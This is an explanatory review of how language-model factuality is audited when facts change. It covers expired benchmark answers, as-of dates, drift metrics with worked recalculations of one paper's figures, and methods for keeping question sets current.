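# Automated auditing of factual accuracy in large language models as facts change

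## What is being audited and why correct answers expire

Automated factuality auditing means using software to check whether a large language model's statements about the world are true. Researchers ask the model questions or collect text it has produced, and a second system checks which statements are correct. That second system is usually built around another language model, often with access to a search engine or a database. Researchers use the scores to compare models and to track one developer's models over time. Many facts change, which makes auditing harder. Ministers resign, sports records are broken and companies drop products, so a stored answer that was correct when it was written can become wrong.

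Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced the SelfAware benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with stored answers) in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, mainly to test whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer. It contains 1,032 such questions and 2,337 answerable ones, which the team took from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, three question sets published between 2016 and 2018. One answerable question asks for the most populated country in the world, and its stored answer is China. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Benchmarks Age* that the right answer is now India, so a model that gives it is marked wrong.

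The stored answer was already going out of date when SelfAware appeared in May 2023. A month earlier, Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth (2023) wrote in the United Nations policy brief *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country* that they expected India's population to reach 1,425,775,850 during April and then pass mainland China's. In July 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) still listed India ahead of China.

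The *target model* is the model under test, here the one that answers India. SelfAware's stored answers are its *answer key*, and a single entry, such as China, is a *reference answer*. China is also an *expired answer* because it was once correct and no longer is. A question is *time-sensitive* if its correct answer can change. The *judge* is a language model that reads the target model's answer, sometimes alongside a reference answer or other evidence, and returns a verdict. (Simple text matching would fail on an answer like "India, since 2023".) The *auditor* is the entire system that does the checking, which may be one judge with an answer key or several models with search tools. When the target model writes a paragraph instead of a name, the auditor usually splits it into *claims*, single statements that it can check one at a time.

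A target model can arrive at the answer "India" in two ways. It can rely on *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever it can state from training alone. That knowledge runs out around the *training cutoff*, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. The model can also search for the answer on a current page. Scores can differ widely between the two methods. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored Claude 4.5 Opus at 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on questions for which it could search. The two question sets differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of search alone.

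People can do this checking well. For *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) graded models' answers to FreshQA, a 600-question benchmark about current facts. On a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed 99% of the time on whether the main answer was right. But the study took more than 50,000 human judgments, its comparison covers models as they stood on April 26, 2023, and each new model or changed fact adds to the work.

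### Four dates in one audit

An audit involves a target model, an answer key, an auditor and the evidence the auditor retrieves, and any of these can be out of date. The target model has a training cutoff, and so does the model the auditor uses. The answer key is only as current as its last check, and each retrieved page has its own date, which it may not show.

Suppose the target model is out of date because its training data end in 2020, and it answers China. A judge using a current key correctly marks this false. It would be a mistake, though, to read that mark as evidence that the model makes things up, because the answer used to be true. The same answer passes against SelfAware's key because the key is out of date in the same way, and the score doesn't reveal this.

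A late training cutoff does not guarantee a current answer, either. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and Phan and Nguyen (2026) built *ViAdminShift*, a Vietnamese-language benchmark, around the change. Of the 67 models they probed, at least 20 had knowledge of the reform, but 14 of those 20 named only the new province for at most 11% of undated questions about old addresses. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%. Undated questions can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge.

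When an answer key is out of date, a correct answer can be marked wrong, as happens with the answer "India" on SelfAware. Outdated keys are common. Jiang and colleagues found that in each of five popular benchmarks, at least 24% of the time-sensitive reference answers had expired by July 2025.

An auditor with outdated knowledge can reach the same wrong verdict without an answer key. A judge working from memory, with training data that end in 2020, rejects the answer "India" as false. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two small judge models accepted none of the true new facts that arrived without a source. Providing evidence only partly solves the problem. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) showed seven models accurate evidence against their own confident mistakes. None reversed more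 than 44% of those mistakes, though the models generally accepted news of recent events more readily.

An auditor that uses a recent model can still make mistakes if its search returns outdated evidence. For example, it may mark the answer "India" false because an old almanac page lists China as the most populous country. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform side by side. Small models unaware of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, against 0–5% for five models that knew about it. Those five also differed in size or provider, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Incomplete records cause similar errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that judges checking whether a cited document was still in force caught markedly fewer replacements when given a record that omitted the replacement than when given only the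 texts.

### How facts change, and how records of them change

Vu and colleagues sort the questions in FreshQA by how long their answers last. The breed of dog that Elizabeth II was famous for keeping is a never-changing fact. The number of vehicle models that Tesla offers is slow-changing, so the answer typically changes over several years. The latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize, is fast-changing, so the answer changes within a year. FreshQA also includes questions with false premises, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play.

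These labels are forecasts and can mislead. One of the never-changing examples asks whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. The answer has been yes since 2023 and will presumably stay yes, but in 2022 the correct answer was still no. In the population question, China was ahead by 823 million to 558 million in 1970 and stayed ahead for about half a century, so someone recording the answer in 2016 might reasonably have labeled it as fixed.

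Cheng and colleagues try to exclude questions whose answers will change. For the search portion of their suite, they kept a question only if all three raters thought its answer was unlikely to change in the next five years. The memory portion includes only static facts and facts whose date is given in the question, such as who was US president in 1995. But one of its published examples is a question about the record of the boxer Cristian Mijares, and the stored answer of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws will be out of date if he fights again.

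Some questions have no settled answer at any date. Yin and colleagues examined 100 of SelfAware's unanswerable questions and classed a quarter of them as having "no scientific consensus", such as whether we are alone in the universe. A good response to such a question expresses uncertainty. Other questions have an answer, but sources disagree about it, as they did for a while about the population question. Fortune reported in January 2023 that India had held no census since 2011 and that, on the country's official projections, it would not pass China until 2026. The magazine added that the official figures were probably an undercount. In 2024, an auditor that found both those projections and the United Nations' figures had some support for either country. It could identify the source of its figures or decline to decide, which is called *abstention*.

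Some reference answers are wrong from the day somebody enters them. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect answers in SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 set of 4,326 short factual questions, and made a cleaned version, *SimpleQA Verified*. They corrected entries where they could and removed questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer. An answer that was never correct should be removed from the key, but an expired answer is still correct for earlier dates, so it makes sense to keep it with an end date.

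Statisticians also revise their estimates of the past. In July 2024, the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) raised the estimate of India's mid-2023 population by 9.4 million and lowered China's by 3.1 million. Earlier projections had put India ahead by only about 3 million on that date, so the revision made its lead roughly five times as large. Hertog and colleagues had warned that their date for India overtaking China was approximate and subject to revision. A rough extrapolation from their figures would now put it sometime in 2022.

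### The as-of date

An auditor therefore needs an *as-of date*, the date for which it judges a statement true or false. Suppose a model wrote in 2020 that China was the world's most populous country, and an auditor reads the sentence in 2026. The claim is true with an as-of date in 2020 but false with one in 2026. Which date to use depends on what the audit is for. Someone about to copy the sentence into a briefing needs it to be true now, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model invents things will find the date of writing more useful.

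FreshQA tests whether an answer is true at the time of the audit. In the stricter of its two grading modes, an answer that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021" earns credit only if the fact has evidently not changed since. Jiang and colleagues collected all their web evidence on July 18 and 19, 2025, so all their verdicts apply as of those two days.

The target model also needs the current date, and where the date is placed affects the answers. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68–100% of the addresses. For most models, the same date worked better in the question itself. With reasoning on, seven of eight models gave no old-only answers when the question had an "as of" prefix.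 These were single runs on a small set, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

A precise as-of date does not always settle the verdict, because sources sometimes revise their figures for past dates, as the United Nations did in 2024. The claim that India was the most populous country on January 1, 2023 is false under the UN's earlier projections but probably true under its revised figures. Two careful auditors, one working before the July 2024 revision and one after, could reach opposite verdicts on it, so an audit record needs the version of the source as well as the as-of date.

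### Accuracy and faithfulness

Factual accuracy is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a supplied document, whether or not the document is right. Suppose a user gives a model an almanac from 2019, tells it to use nothing else, and asks which country has the most people. The faithful answer is China, but the accurate answer is India.

Cheng and colleagues separately score how accurately models answer questions about the world from memory and how well they stay within a supplied document. Models that do well on one can do badly on the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% on the document test, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%.

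An auditor can easily test faithfulness to a source and report the result as accuracy. If it retrieves a page and checks whether the page supports a claim, the result is evidence of accuracy only if the page is right for the as-of date. The same problem arises when a benchmark gives the target model passages to read. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019, supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues ran its time-sensitive questions with and without the passages. Without them, the answers of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched current facts more often than the stored answer key, by 2.67 percentage points. With the passages, its answers matched the stored key more often than current facts, by 12.22 points.

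## Measuring how much of a benchmark has expired

Before reusing an old benchmark, researchers need to know how many of its reference answers have expired and how much this changes a target model's score. Jiang and colleagues tried to measure both in *When Benchmarks Age*, a short paper published in the EACL proceedings in March 2026. They took five benchmarks, looked up current answers in July 2025, and regraded eight models with them. BoolQ, SelfAware and TriviaQA appeared in the previous section. The other two are Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. Researchers still use these benchmarks heavily, and Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each gained more than 1,000 citations in 2024.

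### Finding the current answers

The first step is to pick out the time-sensitive questions. The team asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, whether each question had a checkable answer that could change over time, and took the majority of three votes. Three people then labeled 150 questions by hand. The model had found all the time-sensitive ones, and 90% of its labels were right. The published scores imply that it flagged 90 of the 150 questions, including 15 false alarms whose answers could not change.

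Next, the system looks up the current answer. It searches Wikipedia first, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts an answer from the results. Wikipedia was the source for only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, the system breaks each question into two to four smaller ones, searches Google and collects relevant facts. The Qwen model checks whether the facts are sufficient. If they aren't, it writes a new query and the system searches again, up to 15 times.

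Checking a benchmark for expired answers is fairly cheap. During peer review, Jiang and colleagues reported that looking up 798 questions from Natural Questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each. Nearly all of that was for search fees, and the total excludes the cost of running the Qwen model on the team's own hardware.

Finally, a judge decides whether two answers state the same fact. It compares the reference answer with the current one, and the target model's answer with each of them. Human checkers found the judge right 97% of the time.

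### Three measures and a worked example

Let N be the number of time-sensitive questions. For question i, let kᵢ be the reference answer in the key, wᵢ the current answer from the web, and mᵢ the target model's answer. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ adds up the results over all N questions. Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

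- Dataset Drift Score = (1/N) Σ 1[kᵢ ≠ wᵢ]
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/N) Σ 1[mᵢ = wᵢ and mᵢ ≠ kᵢ]
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/N) Σ (1[mᵢ = wᵢ] − 1[mᵢ = kᵢ])

The drift score is the share of reference answers that disagree with the current answer, so it does not depend on the target model. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer but is scored wrong against the reference answer. The gap is the model's accuracy against the current answers minus its accuracy against the reference answers.

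Suppose a benchmark has 100 time-sensitive questions and 30 of the reference answers have expired. On those 30, a model gives 18 current answers, 9 outdated ones and 3 that were never right. It answers 56 of the other 70 correctly.

| Questions | Model's answer | Count | Right against the world | Right against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | Current | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Expired | Old | 9 | 0 | 9 |
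| Expired | Other | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Not expired | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Not expired | Wrong | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 74 | 65 |

The drift score is 30% and the misleading rate is 18%. The model's accuracy is 74% when graded against current facts and 65% when graded against the benchmark's answer key, a gap of 9 points.

The gap also equals the 18 correct answers that the key marks wrong minus the 9 old answers that it marks right. This holds in general because only these two kinds of grading error affect the gap. An answer that matches both the key and the world counts equally toward both accuracies, as the 56 do here, and an answer that matches neither counts toward neither.

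Grading errors in opposite directions offset each other, so a small gap between the two scores can hide many errors. Llama-3-8B scored 28.69% on TriviaQA's time-sensitive questions whether graded against the benchmark's answer key or current facts, so the gap was zero. But the key marked 28 of the model's current answers wrong and 28 of its outdated answers right, giving a misleading rate of 11.16%.

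### How much of each benchmark is affected

The table gives the reported results. The drift scores and misleading rates apply only to the time-sensitive questions. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably wrong, for reasons given below.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Share of benchmark | Reported drift score | Expired share of whole benchmark | Highest misleading rate |
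|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 251 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% | 19.92% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 450 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% | 17.11% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 798 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% | 24.06% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 160 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% | 23.13% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 276 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% | 22.46% |

Multiplying the drift score by the time-sensitive share gives the expired share of the whole benchmark. An anonymous reviewer of the paper did this calculation and complained that the paper had left it out. On the reported figures, less than 3.2% of the questions have expired answers in three of the five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues replied that the product underestimates the problem, because the bias arises only in the time-sensitive questions and is substantial there.

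Which number matters depends on how someone uses the benchmark. For an overall TriviaQA score, the reviewer is right that expiry hardly matters. Replacing the old answers with current ones would raise GPT-4o-mini's score by about 0.2 points. On TruthfulQA the same change would add about 3 points, which could reorder models with similar scores. For measuring how current a model's knowledge is, the relevant score is the one on time-sensitive questions alone, where the errors are large.

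Outdated answers in a benchmark's key can reverse a ranking. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, asked without passages, Llama-3.1-8B beats Ministral-8B by 70.00% to 54.67% when scored against the key, but Ministral leads by 59.56% to 57.56% when scored against the retrieved answers. The two models are about the same size and came out within a few months of each other.

Of the 40 gaps (eight models on five benchmarks), 28 are positive, meaning that the model agrees with the current answers more often than with the key. The 12 exceptions all come from the four Llama models.

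Jiang and colleagues suggest that expired keys affect newer models more because those models give more up-to-date answers. Up-to-date answers do seem to be the cause, but a later release date doesn't guarantee them. Llama-3.2-3B, released in September 2024, has a lower misleading rate on all five benchmarks than Llama-2-7B, released in July 2023. Llama-3.2-3B is smaller and usually gives fewer current answers, so it has fewer correct answers that conflict with the expired key. GPT-4o-mini gives current answers most often and has the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks.

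The time-sensitive shares in the table are uncertain. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to recognise questions whose answers can change and ran it on 500 questions from each of several benchmarks. It flagged 18% of the Natural Questions sample and 6% of the TriviaQA sample, roughly two to three times the shares in the table. Some of that difference is probably due to false alarms, because in the team's error analysis the classifier labelled stable questions as changeable twice as often as the reverse. Still, the affected share of TriviaQA could be well above 2%, though it would remain small.

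### Two drift scores that don't add up

A drift score of 63.78% would be strange for BoolQ, where every reference answer is yes or no. A search system that answered at random would disagree with the key about half the time. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62.31% of the answers in its training set are "yes". If the time-sensitive questions have a similar balance, a broken search system that always answered "no" would disagree with the key about 62% of the time. Either most of the facts have reversed since 2019, which is hard to believe for questions of this kind, or something has gone wrong.

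The paper's drift score for BoolQ is inconsistent with its accuracy figures. A model's answer can match both the key and the current answer when they agree, but at most one of them when they disagree. The two accuracies can therefore add up to at most 200% minus the drift score. In the 100-question example, where the key and the current answer disagree on 30 questions, the limit is 170% and the accuracies add up to 139%. For BoolQ, the drift score is 63.78%, so the limit is 136.22%, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracies of 77.78% and 73.33% add up to 151.11%.

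BoolQ's drift can be estimated from the rest of the data. On an expired yes/no question, a model that answers yes or no must give either the current answer or the old one. The drift score is therefore the misleading rate plus the share of old answers that the key marks right. That share isn't published, but it equals the misleading rate minus the gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum is 17.11% + 12.67%, or about 30%. The other seven models give estimates between 26% and 28.5%. Drift doesn't depend on the model, so all eight estimates should be identical, and they nearly are. Some retrieved answers may have been neither yes nor no, which would make the true figure higher, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracies limit it to at most 49%. At a drift of 26–30%, about 4% of all BoolQ questions would have expired answers, instead of 8.8%.

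Natural Questions has the opposite problem. By the same calculation, 24.06% of GPT-4o-mini's answers are current but marked wrong by the key, and another 11.02% are old but marked right. The drift score should therefore be at least 35%, because on open questions the model can also give an answer that is neither old nor current. The reported score is 24.19%. An inconsistent judge can produce small discrepancies, such as the roughly one point in SelfAware's figures, but probably not one of 11 points.

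The two doubtful drift scores, 63.78% and 24.19%, match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same two benchmarks to two decimal places. This suggests that someone copied numbers from one table into another by mistake, though it could be a coincidence. The same two scores are also the ends of the range that Jiang and colleagues give for their main result.

Recalculated drift is roughly 26–30% for BoolQ and SelfAware and at least 35% for the other three benchmarks. These values still support the paper's conclusion that expired answers are common. They give less support to its suggestion that older benchmarks have drifted further, because TriviaQA from 2017 and TruthfulQA from 2022 now have nearly the same score and BoolQ is no longer an outlier.

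A benchmark's release date is a poor guide to the age of its answers. Pletenev and colleagues found a TriviaQA question about the current Attorney General for England and Wales whose stored answer is Dominic Grieve. Grieve left the post in 2014, three years before TriviaQA came out.

### What else counts as drift

The drift score counts every disagreement between the key and the search result. Expiry is only one possible cause.

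Retrieval mistakes can also distort the drift score. Human checkers accepted 94 of 105 retrieved answers (89.52%), with moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the same error rate holds elsewhere, wrong lookups could account for as much as 10 points of a measured drift score. TriviaQA's true score might then be closer to 27% than the measured 37%.

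Retrieval can also hide drift. If the search returns an old page, the "current" answer will match the expired one in the key. Jiang and colleagues made this more likely by instructing the Qwen model to accept information that is "not the most recent" and to reject old information only if it is "outdated by more than a decade without mention", a loose standard for a study of outdated facts. The human check may not have caught such cases either. The paper describes it in one place as testing whether answers were factually correct, and in another as testing whether they reflected the evidence found. An answer copied from an old page would pass the second test.

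Some reference answers were wrong from the start. Clark and colleagues rechecked 110 of BoolQ's original answers and disagreed with 11, of which they considered six debatable and five plain errors. If a later search finds the right answer, the error looks just like an expired fact.

One of Jiang and colleagues' examples of an outdated answer may have been wrong from the start. The BoolQ question is whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and the stored answer is yes. They treat this as outdated because viewers can now watch free with adverts. But the passage supplied with the question describes a paid version without adverts, which suggests that the ordinary service was already free, with adverts, at the time.

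To separate expired answers from original mistakes, an auditor needs evidence that the old answer was once correct, ideally with the date it changed. The procedure does not collect this evidence, but an auditor could feasibly check the disagreements by hand, since there are 93 in TriviaQA and 78 in SelfAware.

### Outdated passages and newer models

BoolQ's passages pulled seven of the eight models toward old answers, including the Qwen model described in the previous section. Without the passages, four of the eight had positive gaps on BoolQ. With them, all eight had negative gaps, from −7.56 to −21.33 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap went from 4.44 to −14.89. Llama-2-7B's gap barely changed, but that model already favored the answer key without the passages.

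It would be unfair to count all of this against the models, because Clark and colleagues built BoolQ as a test of reading comprehension.

The eight models Jiang and colleagues tested came out between July 2023 and September 2024. Seven are open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the eighth is GPT-4o-mini. They did not test any large models or reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

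The passage effect persists in stronger models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had changed. It counts only answers that a model got right without help and then got wrong after reading an outdated document. In medicine, reading a single outdated document for each question led GPT-5.5 to get 74 of its 83 correct answers wrong. The failure rates for a Llama and a Qwen model rose from 30% and 37% when the prompt merely included the document to 66% and 75% when it told them to follow it.

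The misleading rates are harder to carry over to newer models. Jiang and colleagues found that larger Qwen models agreed more with current answers. A large model trained after July 2025 would probably know many more of those answers, so the old keys would mark more of its correct answers wrong. Measuring this would take new searches, because the answers from 2025 are expiring too. For example, Natural Questions includes a question about which city will host the next Winter Olympics. The stored answer is Beijing, which Pletenev and colleagues updated to Milan in 2025. Milan hosted the Games in February 2026, so the updated answer has also expired.

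## Keeping questions and answers up to date

A corrected answer can expire again, so a benchmark that stays in use needs a routine for updating it. Maintainers can keep the questions and replace the answers, write new questions, or have a program look up each answer when the test is run. The choice affects what the benchmark measures and how much work it takes to maintain.

### Re-answering the same questions

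FreshQA keeps the same 600 questions and updates their answers. To prepare for these updates, Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and gave each remaining question an expected date for its next review. The question writers also supplied the year each answer last changed and a link to a page supporting it.

People update the questions and answers by hand, and they did so regularly for more than a year. On the project's page, Vu and colleagues promise updates "weekly or upon request". A copy of that page from May 2025, kept by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 54 versions between February 26, 2024 and May 6, 2025, a little less than one a week. The longest gap, from December 18, 2024 to February 3, 2025, was nearly seven weeks, long enough for several fast-changing answers to expire. The next update was due on May 13,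 2025. It is unclear whether the updates have continued in 2026.

The questions can go out of date too. One FreshQA question is how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse. Its premise is false while he is unmarried, but if he marries again, the question becomes an ordinary one whose answer changes over time. The Olympic question is worded for a city, but the 2030 host is a region, the French Alps. Whoever updates the answers therefore also has to reread the questions. Other kinds of benchmark need similar repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports problems in roughly a third of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, with changes in the tasks over time as one of the three main causes.

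Because FreshQA's questions stay the same, newer models may be able to answer many of them without searching. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested models on FreshQA without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro got 74.3% right and GPT-5.2 got 72.2%, which the researchers take as evidence of memorization. But about half of FreshQA consists of questions whose answers never change and questions with false premises, which a good model should handle without searching. On the 154 questions with fast-changing answers, the two models scored 46.8% and 47.4%.

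The models could have earned even those scores without having seen the benchmark. They may have learned the current answers from ordinary news, or an old answer may have become right again. Vu and colleagues give the example of *Succession*, which won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the most recent winner when they wrote. A model trained in 2021 could have answered correctly by giving the 2020 winner.

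### Writing new questions from the news

A model can't have memorized the answers to questions about events after its training cutoff. RealTime QA began applying this idea in June 2022, taking about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from quizzes on news sites. *UnSeenTimeQA* (2024) reports that RealTime QA stopped updating in January 2024. The quizzes continued, and *NeoQA* (2025) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect another 660 questions from the same sources, covering January to September 2024.

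LiveNewsBench automates most of this work:

1. The system takes major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events, and GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query.
2. It collects articles from about 100 approved news outlets, published between 3 days before the event and 11 days after it. On average, 5.3 articles per event pass a relevance check.
3. GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires information from more than one article.
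4. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles, and the system discards the question if the two answers differ.
5. GPT-5.1 checks the question against a reworded version of the writing rules.

One of the researchers then reviewed questions until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15%. The release contains about 1,100 questions, including 340 in the test set. It cost about $700 to build, or roughly 63 cents per question. Zhang and her co-authors promise quarterly updates. Without internet access, seven leading models scored between 10% and 21.5% on the verified questions, while the best search system reached 90%.

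They also argue that the human check makes little difference to the results, because six models rank in the same order on the full test set as on the verified part. However, the 200 verified questions make up 59% of the full set, so the two rankings were likely to agree. The scores on the other 140 questions can be estimated by subtraction, assuming that the models' answers to the shared questions were the same both times. Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about 73% on these and GPT-5.2 about 69%, whereas Gemini was 13.5 points behind on the verified questions. With only 140 questions, this reversal could be due to chance, but the published comparison doesn't show that unchecked questions give the same ranking.

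Writing questions from news articles can be much cheaper. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write multiple-choice questions from single articles published in the previous 24 hours, and then to check the questions for clarity. One day's run produced 2,350 questions for $4.21, less than a fifth of a cent each. Human reviewers found 92% of a sample of 200 questions clear, and every answer they checked matched its source article, although this doesn't show that the articles themselves were accurate.

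### Fresh questions and changing facts

A question about recent news does not necessarily test a changing fact. Zhang and her co-authors tell GPT-5.1 to avoid questions whose answers may change. One of their examples asks which US agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. The answer, the CIA, will stay the same however the news develops. (Several models guessed it without searching, from what they knew of the agency's history.)

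LiveNewsBench therefore tests whether a model can find recent information, but not whether it will stop giving an old answer once a new one replaces it. Testing that requires questions with old answers the model could have learned, such as Phan and Nguyen's questions about Vietnamese provinces. Zhang and her co-authors say they are working on an extension with changing answers.

A news benchmark can also accidentally include questions whose answers may change. A set of news questions on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, includes one from August 2026 that asks how many International Criminal Court judges the United States has sanctioned in total. The stored answer, nine of the 18, will become wrong if the United States sanctions a tenth.

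Adding a date to the question prevents this. Many OKBench questions begin with a phrase such as "As of February 26, 2025". *JFinBench* (2026), which draws its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams, does something similar for law. For an accounting exam held on May 24, 2026, its prompt specifies that the model should apply the laws and standards in force on April 1. The answer to a dated question stays correct, but the question tests knowledge of the facts as of that date. If those facts later change, a model can answer correctly and still be wrong about the present.

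### Regenerating questions from a source

Another option is to generate questions from a large source and regenerate them when the source changes. Ying and colleagues proposed automatic dataset updates in 2024, partly to limit the leakage of test questions into training data. Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues built such a system for Arabic in *AraDynFact* (2026) and ran it on a 2026 copy of Arabic Wikipedia, using one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, for every step.

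The system first splits articles into paragraphs and sentences, and the model breaks each sentence into *atomic facts*, the smallest possible claims. It then rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name. It extracted the fact that people made fabrics from linen and silk from an article on ancient clothing, and turned it into a question about which two natural fabrics people in ancient civilizations used for clothes. Other questions combine several facts and ask for an explanation or a comparison.

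Iacobacci and colleagues selected almost 60,000 articles linked to the category "Middle East". These yielded about 10 million facts and 340,000 questions. The team drew a random 5% of the questions and removed very short ones, which left 13,064 for the test. The judge compares each answer with the facts behind the question and marks it incorrect if any key information is missing. Most of the 17 target models scored between 20% and 45%.

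Nobody wrote or approved the questions individually, so the team needed another way to show that the benchmark works. They compared its ranking of models with rankings from established Arabic benchmarks, such as ArabicMMLU, and report strong positive Spearman correlations (a value of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order). They also found that larger Qwen3 models scored higher than smaller ones.

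These results suggest that AraDynFact measures something like general ability in Arabic. They are weak evidence that its reference answers are correct or current, because a benchmark can rank models well despite many bad questions. Such questions tend to lower every model's score, which leaves the order much the same. For example, *YourBench* (2025), which also writes questions from documents, recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and ranked eight models in the same order as the original. But when people checked 2,000 questions it had written from other documents, they judged only about 85% valid.

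Agreement with static benchmarks is especially weak evidence that a benchmark's answers are up to date. A model that is good at old facts is usually good at recent ones too, so an outdated answer key could rank models in nearly the same order. Checking a few hundred reference answers directly would be stronger evidence.

Using the same model to write the questions and judge the answers adds a different risk. The judge grades against the extracted facts, which is safer than grading from memory, but if Qwen misreads an article, those facts will contain the mistake. A correct answer from the target model would then be marked wrong, with no independent reader to catch the error. Iacobacci and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are not fully answerable and that the judge makes mistakes, but they expect the errors to even out in the long run. Consistent misreadings will not even out, although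 random errors may.

The judge could also favor models from its own family. The results show no obvious sign of this, as Qwen3-32B scored about 30% on most question types, while Gemma-3-27B, a Google model of similar size, scored about 40%. The difficulty labels are less convincing, because the top-scoring model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about the same at each level on "why" and "how" questions. It got 45% of the low-difficulty questions right, 42% of the medium ones and 44% of the high ones.

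Regeneration can also introduce outdated answers, the problem it is meant to solve. The prompt forbids mentioning the source text in questions or adding dates that are missing from the facts. If an article names a minister without giving a date, the result may be an undated question about who the minister is. The answer can become outdated before the next run, or may already be outdated if the Wikipedia article is behind.

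### Looking up answers in a database or on a live page

Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, stores many facts with start and end dates. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) uses them to write questions automatically. Its builders took a copy of Wikidata from August 5, 2024, chose common relations, such as "member of sports team", and wrote a question template for each. Their program sorts the entries for each person or organization by start date to find when an answer changed. If a footballer moved clubs in July 2024, a question about the new club is a fresh test for any model whose training data end before then, and the old club is a known outdated answer.

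Reading a database takes little effort and shows the dates between which each answer holds, but errors in the database carry over into the answers. Wikidata's volunteers may add a new officeholder late or forget to enter an end date for the old one, and a program that relies on those dates will repeat the mistake. Templates also restrict the questions to facts that fit a simple relation. *DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025) builds questions from editors' changes to another structured source, the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles.

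For facts that change daily, a maintainer can store a program that looks up the answer instead of storing the answer itself. Zhou, Gao and colleagues did this for 320 questions in Chinese in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026). One question is whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. While the target model is answering, a script works out tomorrow's date, opens the theater's website and reads the listings. The best models reached only about 46% accuracy.

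An AI agent wrote scripts for 71% of the questions it attempted, and 96.3% of those scripts passed a manual check, so about two-thirds of attempts succeeded. Each script depends on a website's layout and may break when that layout changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore prohibit code that hides errors, so that a broken script stops with an error message that the agent can use to repair it. But a script that reads the wrong part of a new page may still return a believable wrong answer.

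### Replacing part of the set

LiveBench tests mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, mostly with questions whose answers do not expire. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) rotate its questions to stop models from memorizing them. They planned to replace about a sixth of the 1,000 questions each month and keep the new ones private for a month. They gave priority to replacing the oldest and the easiest tasks. They limited the leaderboard to 40–50 models so they could afford to run every model on the new questions.

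Rotation leaves most of the test in place each month, so a maintainer can check whether a changed score comes from the new questions. However, removing easy questions makes the test harder over time, so a model's score can fall even though the model has not changed. If the test covers facts that change, the maintainer would also need to check the remaining answers, since a question could otherwise stay in the test for six months without review.

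### Comparability and leakage

Each method makes a different trade between scores that are comparable across versions and questions that models have not seen.

| Method | Comparing scores across versions | Leakage into training data |
|---|---|---|
| Re-answer fixed questions (FreshQA) | Same questions, but a different key | Questions are public; only answers that changed after the cutoff are new |
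| Write news questions (LiveNewsBench) | Different questions, so all models need a new run | Low at release, higher once models train on that period |
| Regenerate from a source (AraDynFact) | Reasonable if the source selection, question writer and judge stay the same | New wording, but models have probably trained on the articles |
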